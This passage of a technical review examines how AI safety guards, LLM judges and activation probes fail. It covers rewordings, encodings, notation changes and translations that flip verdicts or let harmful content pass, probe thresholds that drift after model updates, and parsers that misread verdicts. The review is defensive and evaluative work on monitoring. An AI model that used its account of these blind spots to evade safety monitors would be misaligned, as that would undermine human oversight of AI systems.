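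The story style had the largest effect. The HarmBench benchmark's own classifier missed 36% of harmful replies, up from 12%, and Google's ShieldGemma missed 70%, up from 50%. Llama Guard 3 missed slightly fewer harmful replies but flagged 18% of harmless ones, up from 12%. Bullet points made all four judges slightly more accurate. The study used only 50 harmful replies, so each one is two percentage points, and it doesn't measure how much results vary by chance. The small differences therefore mean little, but the HarmBench classifier's 24-point rise, or 12 replies, is harder to dismiss.

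Accuracy on the original replies was a poor predictor of robustness. WildGuard was the most accurate of the four judges, but it missed all 50 harmful replies after Eiras and colleagues added harmless text to them. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) also found that judges that agree more with humans are not necessarily more robust to surface changes.

Paraphrasing a reply can change a guard's verdict, mainly when the guard rated the original unsafe. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested six guards on paraphrased replies and counted a flip if any paraphrase of a reply changed its label. Labels flipped for fewer than 1% of the replies that a guard had confidently rated safe, but for 36% to 75% of those it had confidently rated unsafe. The second range may be too high because one small model both wrote the paraphrases and checked that they kept the meaning, and it may have softened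 some of the unsafe replies.

### Reworded policies

Many guards and judges also receive a written policy, which a company may edit for clarity without meaning to change any rule. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tests the effect of such edits. The judges had to decide whether an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with software tools, had followed a safety policy. The researchers changed the policy's sentence structure, replaced words with synonyms, or moved the exceptions to the front. Three annotators had to agree that a new version kept the same rules, scope, exceptions and threshold.

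As a control, they also replaced a strict policy with a lenient one. Here the verdicts should change, and from "unsafe" to "safe".

| Judge | Verdicts changed, identical policy | Verdicts changed, reworded policy | Difference in points | Verdicts changed, strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 7.9% | 1.1 | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 4.3% | 3.6 | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 8.5% | 3.5 | 70.5% |
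| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 8.7% | 7.6 | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | 5.5% | −0.8 | 59.0% |

Accounting for the noise floor changes which models look unstable. GPT-5.4-mini changed more verdicts than Claude Haiku 4.5 after a rewording, but nearly all of its changes would probably have happened without the rewording. Gemini 3 Flash showed the largest effect beyond noise, even excluding the 153 comparisons in which it returned a malformed verdict. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the most disruptive edit was moving the exceptions to the front, at 9.1 points above its noise floor.

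In tests by Weng and colleagues, judges reacted more strongly to a real policy change than to cosmetic ones. The lenient policy changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, all but one of them in the expected direction, while no cosmetic edit had an effect above 10.4 points. These figures don't support the researchers' conclusion that judges react to both kinds of change with comparable strength. They also criticize GPT-5.6-sol, the largest model tested, because 31% of its flips under equivalent policies fell on clear cases. Those flips may be ordinary noise, since the model changed its verdict no more often after a rewording than on an identical rerun.

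The results also depend on the policy. GPT-5.4-mini was the least affected of the four smaller judges under the first policy and the most affected under a second one. A company would have to run the test on its own policy to learn much about its filter.

The verdict can even depend on which letter stands for which answer. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), swapping the letters assigned to "flag" and "do not flag" cut the false-positive rate of Llama-3.1-8B on one benchmark from 97% to 33%. The same swap raised the share of harmful items that Gemma-2-9B missed on another benchmark from 6% to 46%. These are older, small models, and the newer ones in the other studies are mostly steadier.

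### The same action in another notation

A guard for an AI agent checks each action before the agent carries it out. In the shop, the action might be refunding order 4417. The agent could write the refund as JSON, a line of Python or an operating system command, with the same effect on the shop's bank account.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *ToolRosetta*, rewrote actions in this way and used a program to check that each version kept the same tool and values. The command form raised the false-positive rates of four specialised guards by between 21 and 47 points. One of them, TS-Guard, went from blocking 7.8% of harmless actions to 29%. A fifth specialised guard, StepGuard, hardly changed, and the error rates of the leading general models changed by at most 3.4 points. The researchers could not say which property protected StepGuard, because they compared only five specialised guards.

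Language had a similar but smaller effect. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026), by the same two researchers, changed only the user's request and left the agent's actions alone. Rewording the request in English changed at most 1.4% more verdicts than the noise floor on any general model. Translating it affected small guards more. Among the nine smallest, the excess averaged 1.5 points for French and 4.4 for Amharic. The verdicts of the strongest general models again barely changed.

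An average can hide a severe failure on one request. TS-Guard blocked 12% of the agent's steps on a request for a highly rated hotel in Paris, but 92% after the request was translated into Turkish.

Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdicts in every language, and when the researchers removed the request. It judged the actions from the rest of the record, which was enough on this benchmark. In the shop, though, a guard that ignores the request might not distinguish a refund the customer asked for from one that nobody wanted.

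### Unread or unenforced

An encoding changes the characters of a text, sometimes so much that a guard can no longer recognise the words. If an encoded harmful prompt gets past a guard, the guard may never have represented the harmful content in its activations, or it may have represented it and returned "safe" anyway. *Unread or Unenforced?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tries to distinguish these two explanations in Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard.

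The researchers trained a probe on each guard's activations to separate harmful from harmless prompts in plain text. They then applied it, without retraining, to the same guard's activations for 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts under 19 encodings. If the probe still separates the two groups, some of the content has apparently survived the encoding. They read the guard's verdict from the same run, after correcting an early error about which token held it.

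A probe can succeed for the wrong reasons, so the researchers added checks one after another. The table shows for how many of the 19 encodings the probe still seemed to detect content.

| Checks applied | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Better than chance | 17 | 12 |
| Also controlling for length | 6 | 7 |
| Also better than on encodings that the model cannot decode | 4 | 4 |
| Also tested on prompts absent from training | 3 | 4 |

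The length check removed the most. Harmful and harmless prompts differed in length both before and after encoding, so a probe could separate them by length alone.

The third check used the language models from which the guards were built. These models could not decode most of the 19 encodings, so a high probe score on those encodings could not come from the content. This removed the most striking result, in which Llama Guard 3 seemed to represent the harm in 77 of 100 prompts but blocked none of them. The last check in the table dealt with memory, because the probe had trained on the plain versions of the same prompts and could partly recognise them.

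Under one encoding, WildGuard blocked 25 of 100 harmful prompts. But it also blocked 44 of 100 harmless plain-text prompts when they came with the same surrounding instructions, so its blocking under that encoding was weak evidence that it had detected harm. This check left three encodings for each guard.

The clearest remaining case was a single surface change of characters. Both guards blocked most harmful prompts in this form, but Llama Guard 3 represented and still passed about 8 of 100, and WildGuard about 7. Depending on how the researchers split the prompts, the estimates ranged from 2 to 16 for Llama Guard 3 and from 2 to 14 for WildGuard. Without the memory check, the estimates of 8 and 7 would have been 17 and 23.

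The cause of the failures under the heavier encodings is unknown. Neither guard blocked more than 2 of 100 harmful prompts under any of them, which could mean that the guards were unable to decode the text. But the content may also be present in a form that the probe can't detect, because the probe tests for only one simple kind of pattern in one place. Even when the probe detects the information, the guard may be unable to use it in its verdict. Zhang and colleagues propose removing the information from the activations to see whether the verdict changes, but they have not yet done this.

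### Two kinds of repair

The two failures need different repairs. If a guard does not represent the content, training it on more correct verdicts won't help, because it has nothing to base a better verdict on. Someone has to convert the text back into a familiar form first, or train the guard to understand the unfamiliar one. Demirkiran and Ernstberger converted agent actions back, using a parser of about forty lines that turned their Python and command versions into the original notation. This restored the original verdicts exactly, but only because the parser could reverse every change. It would not work on arbitrary code written by an agent.

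If the content is there and the verdict is still wrong, the decision itself needs to change. The added refusals seem to be such a case, since GPT-4o-mini gave far better verdicts when the prompt told it to grade only the content. Feng and colleagues got a similar result in seven guards, without changing the prompt or retraining the model, by switching off the internal components that responded to added refusals. These components made up between 0.7% and 8.6% of the total. The average share of harmful replies whose verdict an added refusal could flip fell from 16.39% to 3.44%. The guards remained about as accurate on ordinary replies and could still recognise real refusals.

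Training a guard to be consistent can make it less accurate, and a tester who measures only verdict changes will miss this. Pinneri and Louizos trained guards to give every paraphrase of a reply the same score. When the target was the average score, the guards changed their verdicts less often, partly because they had begun to rate nearly everything as safe, and they became less accurate. A more cautious target cut verdict changes by more than half on average and raised accuracy by about 2.5%. The improvement did not fully carry over to styles absent from the training, where the larger Llama Guard changed its verdict on 10% of the replies it had confidently rated safe, up from 6.5% before this training.

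## How a model update moves a fixed threshold

A filter's decision about a text can also change when a company replaces the model it relies on. This affects probes most, because a probe reads the assistant's activations, and a new assistant computes different activations for every message. A guard model reads text, so it works as before when the company upgrades its assistant.

### A probe left in place

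A linear probe gives each prompt the score

`score = w·x + b`

x is the average of the prompt's activations at one layer of the model, w is the learned weights, as before, and b is a learned constant. After fitting w and b to labelled prompts, an engineer scores a separate set of harmless prompts to choose the threshold. To flag 1% of 1,000 harmless prompts, the engineer has to set the threshold near the tenth-highest score. Kramár and colleagues fitted their probes to a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their findings informed the probes that Google has put into Gemini.

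These numbers all come from the old model. If the new model's activations have the same number of dimensions, the software will still multiply them by the old w and compare the result with the old threshold, without raising an error. But if the update shifts the average activations of harmless prompts by d, their average score shifts by w·d, and a different share of those prompts reaches the threshold.

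### An example with normal scores

Suppose the scores of harmless and harmful prompts are each normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with a mean of 0 for harmless prompts and 3 for harmful ones. A threshold of 2.326 flags 1% of the harmless prompts. An update then raises or lowers every score by 1.

| Change in every score | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
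| None | 1% | 75% | 0.983 |
| Up by 1 | 9.2% | 95% | 0.983 |
| Down by 1 | 0.04% | 37% | 0.983 |

AUROC stays the same because adding a constant to every score preserves their order. A company that checked only AUROC after the update could not tell whether its filter now flagged nine times as many harmless messages or missed most of the harmful ones.

An update can also change how widely the scores spread. If the harmless scores have mean m and standard deviation s after the update, and the threshold is T, the share of harmless prompts flagged is

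`1 − Φ((T − m)/s)`

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Statisticians call the mean and the spread the first two moments of a distribution, so this is a two-moment model. If the mean stays at 0 and the standard deviation grows to 1.5, the filter flags 6% of harmless prompts. The two changes can also cancel. If the mean rises to 1 and the standard deviation shrinks to 0.57, the filter still flags 1%, although nearly every score is different.

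### Sixteen public updates

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this effect in 16 updates between public models of up to 9 billion parameters. For each update, they trained a linear probe on the older model, set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and applied the same probe and threshold to the newer model. They tested two of the updates on two datasets, for a total of 18 cases. A case failed closed if the false-positive rate at least doubled, and failed open if the rate fell by at least half.

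In the first phase of the study, eight of nine cases failed closed. In the second phase, two of nine failed closed, one failed open and six did neither. The table lists some of the cases from both phases.

| Update | Test data | False-positive rate, after ÷ before | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to chat model | Aegis 2.0 | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
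| Gemma 2 9B, base to chat model | Aegis 2.0 | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, base models | Aegis 2.0 | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to chat model | Aegis 2.0 | 1.6 | 37.1% → 42.7% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| Tulu 3 8B, last training stage | WildGuardMix | 0.9 | 82.8% → 81.4% | 0.987 → 0.987 |
| Mistral 7B chat model, version 0.1 to 0.2 | WildGuardMix | 0.06 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

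The largest rise, in the top row, was from 1.01% to 15.12%, or from about 10,000 flags per million harmless requests to about 151,000. The ratio in the table is higher than 15 because it averages the ratios from 1,000 random splits of the data. AUROC fell by 0.0058 in this case and changed by no more than that in the others.

After this update, the probe also caught twice as many harmful prompts, just as it would have with a lower threshold. In the earlier example, where 200 of a million daily requests are harmful, it would catch about 158 of them instead of 79. But for each additional harmful request it caught, it would raise about 1,800 more false alarms. Detection rose in all ten cases that failed closed.

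The case that failed open, in the bottom row, is more worrying because fewer flags can look like an improvement. The filter almost stopped flagging harmless users, but its detection rate also fell by half. The study found only one such case, so it can't show how common they are.

The phases differ in too many ways for their counts to show which kinds of update are safer. In the first phase, most updates turned a base model, which continues a text, into a chat model, and the probe read the bare prompt. In the second phase, nearly all updates started from a model that already had some chat training, and the probe read the prompt inside each model's chat format. In both second-phase cases that failed closed, the text around the prompt also changed, which may have contributed.

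Even the direction of the error can depend on the probe. Shire and Kim repeated the second phase with probes that read only the last token's activations instead of an average, choosing the best layer again. This time three cases failed open and none failed closed. The update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1's chat model doubled the false-positive rate with the averaging probe but halved it with the last-token probe. A company therefore has to measure its own probe rather than rely on a published result for the same update.

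A more complex probe doesn't avoid the problem. When Shire and Kim replaced the linear probe with a small neural network, the false-positive rate still at least doubled in seven of the nine first-phase cases. A looser threshold reduced the number of failures but didn't eliminate the shift. Six of the 18 cases failed at a 5% target, compared with 11 at 1%. In the five cases that no longer failed, the false-positive rate had moved by a factor of between 2.1 and 3.2 at the 1% target, and it still moved by a factor of at least 1.6 at 5%.

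In their experiments, Shire and Kim assume that a company would replace a model but keep the same probe and threshold. They don't claim that any company has done so.

### What moves the scores

Changes in the mean and spread of the harmless scores explain most of the change in the false-positive rate. To test this, Shire and Kim shifted and stretched the old scores to match the mean and spread of the new ones, then counted how many reached the threshold. Before seeing the second-phase results, they predicted that this estimate would be within a factor of 1.5 of the measured change at least 80% of the time. It was that close in 90.5% of 63 combinations of update and layer, compared with 73.0% when they shifted the scores without stretching them. In many of those combinations, the false-positive rate had barely changed, which made the result easy to match. In the 22 where it had changed by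 more than a factor of 1.5, shifting and stretching gave an estimate within that factor of the measured change in 17, and shifting alone did in 9.

This is an explanation, not a forecast. The mean and spread come from running the same prompts through the new model, so nobody could have calculated them before the update.

Shire and Kim also trained one Mistral model further on different data to see which kinds of training move a threshold. After 25 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the false-positive rate was off its target by a factor of about 10 on average across the layers. After 25 steps on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, the factor was about 1.6. In both cases, the error was largest after the fewest steps. Each result comes from a single training run.

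A possible reason is that safety training moves even harmless prompts toward what the old probe classifies as harmful. The movement was nearly at right angles to the probe's direction, with a cosine of about 0.04 after the 25 safety steps. But it was so large, about 51 standard deviations, that its small component along that direction still shifted the scores a lot. Shire and Kim offer this as an interpretation and have not shown it is the cause.

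Some users can also see a larger change than the average. After the update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the probe flagged 17% more ordinary harmless prompts but 2.2 times as many prompts from XSTest, a set of safe requests that resemble unsafe ones. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) saw a similar rise in flags on harmless prompts that sound harmful, although those probes used a default threshold instead of one set for a target rate. A company whose customers often ask about security or medicine should include such questions among its test prompts.

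### Three checks after an update

To check whether an update has moved the threshold, an engineer can look at the ranking of the scores, their whole distribution, or the false-positive rate.

The ranking check comes from *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026), which counted a probe as badly degraded if its AUROC fell by at least 0.05 and as unusable if its AUROC fell below 0.70. Shire and Kim combined these criteria into a rule that raises an alarm if either is met. The rule needs labelled harmful and harmless prompts.

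The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs only stored harmless prompts. The engineer scores them with the old and new models, and the test measures the largest gap between the two cumulative score distributions. If the gap is larger than chance would explain, the test raises an alarm.

The estimated-rate check uses the same stored prompts but applies the two-moment formula to them, with the old mean and spread (m₀ and s₀) and the new ones (m₁ and s₁):

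`G = [1 − Φ((T − m₁)/s₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − m₀)/s₀)]`

G is the estimated factor by which the false-positive rate has changed. The check raises an alarm if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the invented example where every score rises by 1, G is about 9.2.

Shire and Kim tried all three on 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer from the first phase. The false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved in about 103 of them. They also tried counting how many stored prompts reached the threshold before and after the update.

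| Check | Failures caught | False alarms where nothing had failed |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC rule | 1.9% | 0% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 96.6% | 45.7% |
| Estimated false-positive rate | 91.8% | 10.2% |
| Direct count on stored prompts | 93.6% | 11.4% |

The AUROC rule caught two of the 103 failures. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test caught nearly all of them, but it also raised an alarm in almost half of the cases without a failure, because it reacts to any change in the scores. For example, it would react to the invented update whose changes in mean and spread cancel out and leave the false-positive rate at 1%.

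Estimating the rate worked about as well as counting it. A count on 1,000 prompts depends on the ten or so that reach the threshold, while the estimate uses all 1,000 scores but assumes they are roughly normal. Neither method is exact, and on the update to Qwen2.5's chat model, the estimate caught only about one in three failures. Some of these errors are probably borderline cases, since a rate that rises 1.9-fold counts as harmless and one that rises 2.1-fold counts as a failure.

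The AUROC rule is still useful for a different kind of damage. Duan tested probes for four purposes on two open models and found that light fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights, lowered AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, did so in only 1.9%. Across all updates, AUROC fell by at least that much in 57% of cases for personal-data probes and 8% for refusal probes. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) found losses of roughly 8 to 10 points after fine-tuning a small Qwen model to refuse harmful requests.

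Shire and Kim's own fine-tuned models lost a median of about 0.009 AUROC, compared with Duan's 0.037. The studies used different models, data and amounts of training, and nobody has established which of these differences explains the gap.

### Resetting the threshold

If the rate has changed, the simplest repair is to run the stored harmless prompts through the new model and choose the threshold again. In the invented example where every score rises by 1, the new threshold is 3.326, and the filter again flags 1% of harmless prompts and catches 75% of harmful ones. The engineer needs the stored prompts, because their old scores can't be used to set a threshold for the new model, but doesn't need new labels or a new probe. The label-free checks already score these prompts with the new model, so resetting the threshold at every update adds almost no work.

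In the nine first-phase cases, resetting the threshold brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. But those averages come from 1,000 random splits of the data, and a company resets its threshold only once. With 1,000 stored prompts and a 1% target, a single reset will typically miss the target by about 30%.

More prompts reduce this error. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives a rule for the number of harmless prompts n that a team needs to measure a false-positive rate p to within a fraction r of its value, with 95% confidence:

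`n ≈ 4/(r²p)`

Measuring a rate of 1% to within a tenth of its value takes 40,000 prompts. For a rate of 0.1%, it takes 400,000.

Berlin, who works on AI security at Cisco, also proposes recalibrating the whole range of scores at each release instead of one threshold. A score of 0.5 would then always mean that 0.1% of harmless items score as high or higher, and a score of 0.7 would mean 0.01%. Customers could keep their rules when the model behind the scores changes. In a test on credit card transactions, the raw scores at those two points were 0.0207 and 0.9993, so a raw score is a poor guide to the false-alarm rate. On new transactions, a calibrated threshold of 0.5 flagged 0.1005% of the legitimate ones. The test used a single fraud detector, so it shows that the calibration is accurate for one release but not that it stays accurate after an update.

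Resetting the threshold doesn't guarantee that the filter still detects harmful prompts, because the reset uses only harmless ones. Suppose an update leaves all the harmless scores in the invented example unchanged but lowers the mean of the harmful scores from 3 to 2. The false-positive rate stays at 1%, the checks on harmless prompts show no change, and the reset returns the old threshold. But the share of harmful prompts caught falls from 75% to 37%. AUROC also falls, from 0.983 to 0.921, so the AUROC rule would flag this update. A company needs both kinds of check, and it needs labelled harmful prompts to measure the detection rate.

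Losses of this kind are smaller after real updates. After the Mistral update with the largest rise, the reset probe caught 35.1% of the harmful prompts in Aegis 2.0, down from 39.6% before the update, and 62.6% of those in WildGuardMix, down from 71.3%. In Duan's tests of probes that detect harmful requests, the median fall in AUROC was only 0.024, but the median fall in the share caught at a 1% false-positive rate was 10 percentage points. Resetting the threshold can't recover that loss, because the comparison already holds the false-positive rate at 1%.

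The repair also requires the stored prompts to resemble current harmless traffic. Otherwise, the new threshold will suit a different set of users. The company must protect the prompts too, because anyone who can tamper with them can distort the threshold and weaken the filter.

Using unlabelled live traffic instead is riskier. An engineer could choose the new threshold so that the filter flags the same share of traffic as before, but if harmful requests have become more common, that threshold will be too high. When Shire and Kim raised the share of harmful prompts from 1% to 5% between the two samples, the filter caught only 20% to 32% of them.

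Another repair, called realignment, leaves the threshold alone and converts the new model's activations into the form the old probe was trained on. The engineer runs the same prompts through both models and fits a mathematical map from the new activations to the old ones. In one set of tests, Duan found that this repaired all 111 degraded probes, counting a probe as repaired if it recovered at least half of its lost AUROC or got back above 0.70. Shire and Kim tried two such maps in the first phase and measured the false-positive rate instead. The rate was still off its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all nine cases with one map and in six of nine with the other. An engineer who realigns a probe therefore still has to check the threshold.

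Customers of hosted filters face a similar problem, but they don't control the updates. OpenAI says in its *Moderation* guide that it plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service, so rules based on the category scores may need recalibration. If the shop blocks every message with a violence score above 0.6, an upgrade could change how many customers it turns away, even if its own software stays the same. The shop would have to rescore a stored set of harmless messages regularly, because it may not know when the model has changed.

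## How a verdict is lost or misread

A guard model's verdict is text, unlike a probe's score, so a parser must read it before the system can block a message. If the guard outputs "unsafe" but the parser returns "safe", the message passes. Retraining the guard or changing its threshold wouldn't fix this, because its verdict was already correct.

### Ways to read a verdict

Software can read a guard model's verdict before the model finishes writing. Before a language model writes a token, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software can compare the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" at the position where the verdict belongs and take the more probable one. Zhang and colleagues read the verdicts of Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard this way.

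The other methods use the written text. A word search looks for "unsafe" or "yes" anywhere in the output. With a verdict line, the prompt requires a line in a fixed form, such as "Verdict: unsafe", and the parser accepts nothing else. With JSON, the verdict has its own named field, and constrained decoding can force the guard to fill it in. A second language model can also extract the verdict from the output. This works with almost any wording, but the second model's answer is text too, so it needs its own parser.

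Parsers often try several methods in turn. Young's parser had to handle ten guards with different formats, so it accepted yes-or-no answers, tagged scores and labelled lines, and also searched for words that suggested refusal or permission. Each extra rule lets a parser read some outputs it would otherwise miss, but a loose rule can also make it report a verdict when the text doesn't contain one.

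### The wrong token and the wrong word

Zhang and colleagues initially compared the probabilities of the two labels at the start of the output. One of their guards writes two line breaks before its verdict, so both labels had low probability there. One label still scored higher than the other, and the comparison gave a block rate of zero for a guard that blocks almost everything.

Suppose that at the first token a line break has a probability of 0.999, "safe" has 0.00002 and "unsafe" has 0.00001. Software that compares only the probabilities of the two labels returns "safe", even though "unsafe" might have a probability of 0.97 two tokens later. Spaces can cause a similar error, because a word with a space before it is often a different token from the word alone. Software that looks up the wrong version compares two numbers that have little to do with the verdict.

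A parser that searches for a verdict word can misread the verdict when one label contains another. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) tested whether small models give up correct answers when a user objects. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, could return CORRECT, INCORRECT, RETRACTED or UNCLEAR. In the first run, the parser began by checking whether the output contained the string CORRECT, which also appears in INCORRECT, so it counted every INCORRECT verdict as CORRECT. It recorded 190 CORRECT, 0 INCORRECT, 10 RETRACTED and 0 UNCLEAR. The repaired parser matches whole words and tests for INCORRECT first.

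In a content filter, a search that looks for "safe" first would let everything through, because "unsafe" contains "safe". A search for "vulnerable" in a report on a piece of code would wrongly flag code described as "not vulnerable". Matching whole words prevents the first error but not the second.

Word searches also fail when a text mentions one answer and settles on another. If the correct answer is Mars, a model that abandons it may write that it was Venus after all and not Mars, and a search for "Mars" will count this as correct. Such a search put the rates at which the two models gave in about 18 and 24 percentage points lower than the judge's verdicts did.

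### Verdicts cut short

Some outputs end before the verdict. In a pilot study, Ayyagari asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare two answers and give a verdict of A, B or tie. About 24% of its outputs had no readable verdict, compared with almost none of Claude Haiku 4.5's. The explanation came first and normally took a few hundred tokens, but in the failed outputs it reached the 4,096-token limit before the verdict.

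Ayyagari attributes this to looping, since a model at temperature zero can repeat the same words until it reaches the limit. The pilot also used the model's minimum reasoning budget, which Ayyagari thinks caused the loops, so 24% is probably not typical of this model.

For the main study, a schema required an explanation followed by one of the three verdicts, and at least 99.8% of verdicts were then readable for every judge and benchmark. It isn't clear why this worked so well, since a loop inside the explanation field would still run into the limit. Constrained decoding may also steer the model away from loops, but Ayyagari didn't test this.

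A schema helps only if the provider enforces it. Weng and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash accepted the setting for JSON output but returned ordinary prose without an error. To treat all their judges alike, they asked for JSON in the prompt and did not enforce it for any judge.

Requiring the verdict at the start of the output doesn't always prevent its loss to a token limit. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, tested how well language models find security flaws in code and required the verdict on the first line. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, GPT-5.2 produced no verdict line in 19.3% of its outputs, probably because its reasoning came first and used up the limit. At 4,096 tokens, the share fell to 0.6%. DeepSeek-R1 lost 11% of its verdicts at 4,096 tokens and 0.6% at 32,768, so a limit that suits one model can be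 too low for another.

### Guards that answer the prompt

Two of the ten guards that Young tested sometimes answered a prompt instead of classifying it. Nvidia's Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of its outputs and IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%. Young got these figures from an automatic search for long, conversational outputs and checked only a sample by hand. According to Young, this happened because both guards began as general assistants and their safety training did not fully override their earlier training to be helpful.

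Some of the answers contained the harmful material the prompt had asked for, and Young argues that this turns a guard into a source of harm. That depends on whether anyone can see the guard's output. If the output goes only to a parser, the main danger is a wrong verdict, because a long answer may well contain "safe" or "yes", and a loose word search will accept that word as the verdict.

The guard's instructions also matter. When Young tried seven prompt templates, between 13% and 21% of Nemotron's outputs contained no readable classification.

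A judge may also refuse to assess a text, and providers report refusals differently. Anthropic's service gives "refusal" as the reason for stopping, services in OpenAI's format give "content_filter", and Google's gives "SAFETY" or "RECITATION". *JudgeSense* (2026) warns that code recognising only one provider's label will report no refusals from any other.

### What to do without a verdict

When a verdict is missing, the product still has to do something with the message.

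| Choice | Harmful messages | Ordinary users | Error rates in a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | Pass | Notice nothing | More misses |
| Block | Stop | Lose harmless messages too | More false alarms |
| Retry | Depends on what happens if the retry fails | Wait longer | Hide failures on the first attempt |
| Ask another model | Depends on the other model | Wait longer | Describe the two models together |
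| Record as unknown | Still need a decision | Still need a decision | Depend on how the tester counts unknowns |

Suppose that a random 1% of verdicts are unreadable in the invented product, which gets 1,000,000 requests a day, 200 of them harmful. The 10,000 affected requests include about 2 harmful ones. Blocking them all stops those 2 but also 9,998 harmless requests, which almost doubles the product's false alarms. Allowing them all lets the 2 harmful requests through. For most products, allowing them would look like the better choice.

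Missing verdicts may not be random. If a product allows messages that have no verdict, anyone who can make the verdict go missing can bypass the filter. If it blocks them, a customer whose ordinary messages always confuse the parser can't use the product.

Retrying helps with a lost connection but often not with a bad output. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), a test of judges for AI agents' tool calls, about 3.3% of the judges' outputs had no verdict even after two retries. The retries recovered fewer than 5% of the persistent failures. If a guard at temperature zero loops or answers the prompt instead of judging it, it will probably do the same on a retry.

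If a guard's output has no verdict, another guard can read the original message and give its own. A second model that reads only the failed output may have no information to base a verdict on, and may return one anyway. When Cichoń and Dmitruk gave 86 empty outputs to Grok 4.3, it returned "not vulnerable" for all of them. Three other models each read about 5,200 outputs that had no verdict line, and each declined to give a verdict at most 0.3% of the time. A product that uses such a reader should check for empty outputs first, or a crashed guard will look like one that found nothing wrong.

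### Error rates with missing verdicts

Testers often leave unreadable outputs out of their results, which is harmless only if those outputs are a random sample. Suppose a test has 50 blunt harmful prompts, of which the guard catches 45, and 50 disguised ones, of which it catches 20. The guard catches 65% overall. If 40 verdicts go missing at random, the catch rate among the remaining 60 will still be about 65%. If all 40 come from the disguised prompts, the guard will have caught about 49 of the remaining 60, or 82%.

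Young's results for Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B seem to include many prompts with no readable verdict. The guard flagged 49.9% of harmful prompts and allowed 12.5%, which leaves 37.6% apparently without a verdict. The same subtraction leaves only 8.6% of harmless prompts. The guard's error rates therefore depend heavily on how a system handles missing verdicts.

| Missing verdicts | Harmful prompts missed | Harmless prompts blocked |
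|---|---|---|
| Allowed | 50.1% | 25.7% |
| Blocked | 12.5% | 34.3% |
| Left out | 20.0% | 28.1% |

A product that uses this guard has to allow or block the unread messages, so it will never have the error rates in the bottom row.

When missing verdicts can't be recovered, a tester can report a range. Weng and colleagues did this for Gemini 3 Flash in their test of reworded safety policies. They dropped 55 of 300 cases because the judge had returned unreadable verdicts under the original policy. The other 245 cases gave three comparisons each, or 735 in total. In 153 of these, the judge's verdict under the reworded policy was unreadable, even with two retries allowed. In the 582 readable comparisons, rewording changed 7.6 points more verdicts than the noise floor. Counting every unreadable verdict as a change raises the effect to 26.6 points.

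The possible range is wider than that. The 7.6 figure assumes that the missing verdicts would have changed as often as the readable ones. If none of them had changed, the effect would be about 5.8 points. The upper figure leaves out the 55 dropped cases and would be about 40 points if those had all changed too.

Gemini 3 Flash was still the judge most affected by rewording, because even 5.8 points is more than any other judge's result. When Weng and colleagues later collected new data, Gemini's range was 3.2 to 17.7 points, and DeepSeek-V3.2, which had no missing verdicts in the original study, scored 4.0. Which of the two was more sensitive in the new data therefore depended on the unreadable verdicts.

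A scoring rule can also hide missing verdicts. *Aletheia* (2026) describes a small model for judging code that returned a readable verdict only 43% of the time. The model still scored well on a measure that treated an unreadable verdict as a tie between two candidate programs, but it did worse than chance when unreadable verdicts counted as failures.

Missing verdicts sometimes matter less than this. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), 4.6% of verdicts were unreadable. Changing the judge's prompt moved the tested models' safety scores by 11.5 points on average, whether the researchers excluded the unreadable verdicts or counted them as safe. Counting them as harmful raised the average to 13.7 points. This made more difference where the prompt change had originally had little effect. GPT-4.1's score, for example, moved by 5.5 points instead of 2.1.

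### How often extraction matters

Most outputs in a well-designed test are easy to parse. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) asked a judge for JSON but did not enforce the format. The parser removed stray formatting, looked for a JSON object and, if that failed, searched for one of the permitted labels. If it found none, it recorded the verdict as unknown, which counted as a safety failure. None of the 72,620 outputs was recorded as unknown, so a different rule for unknown verdicts would not have changed the results.

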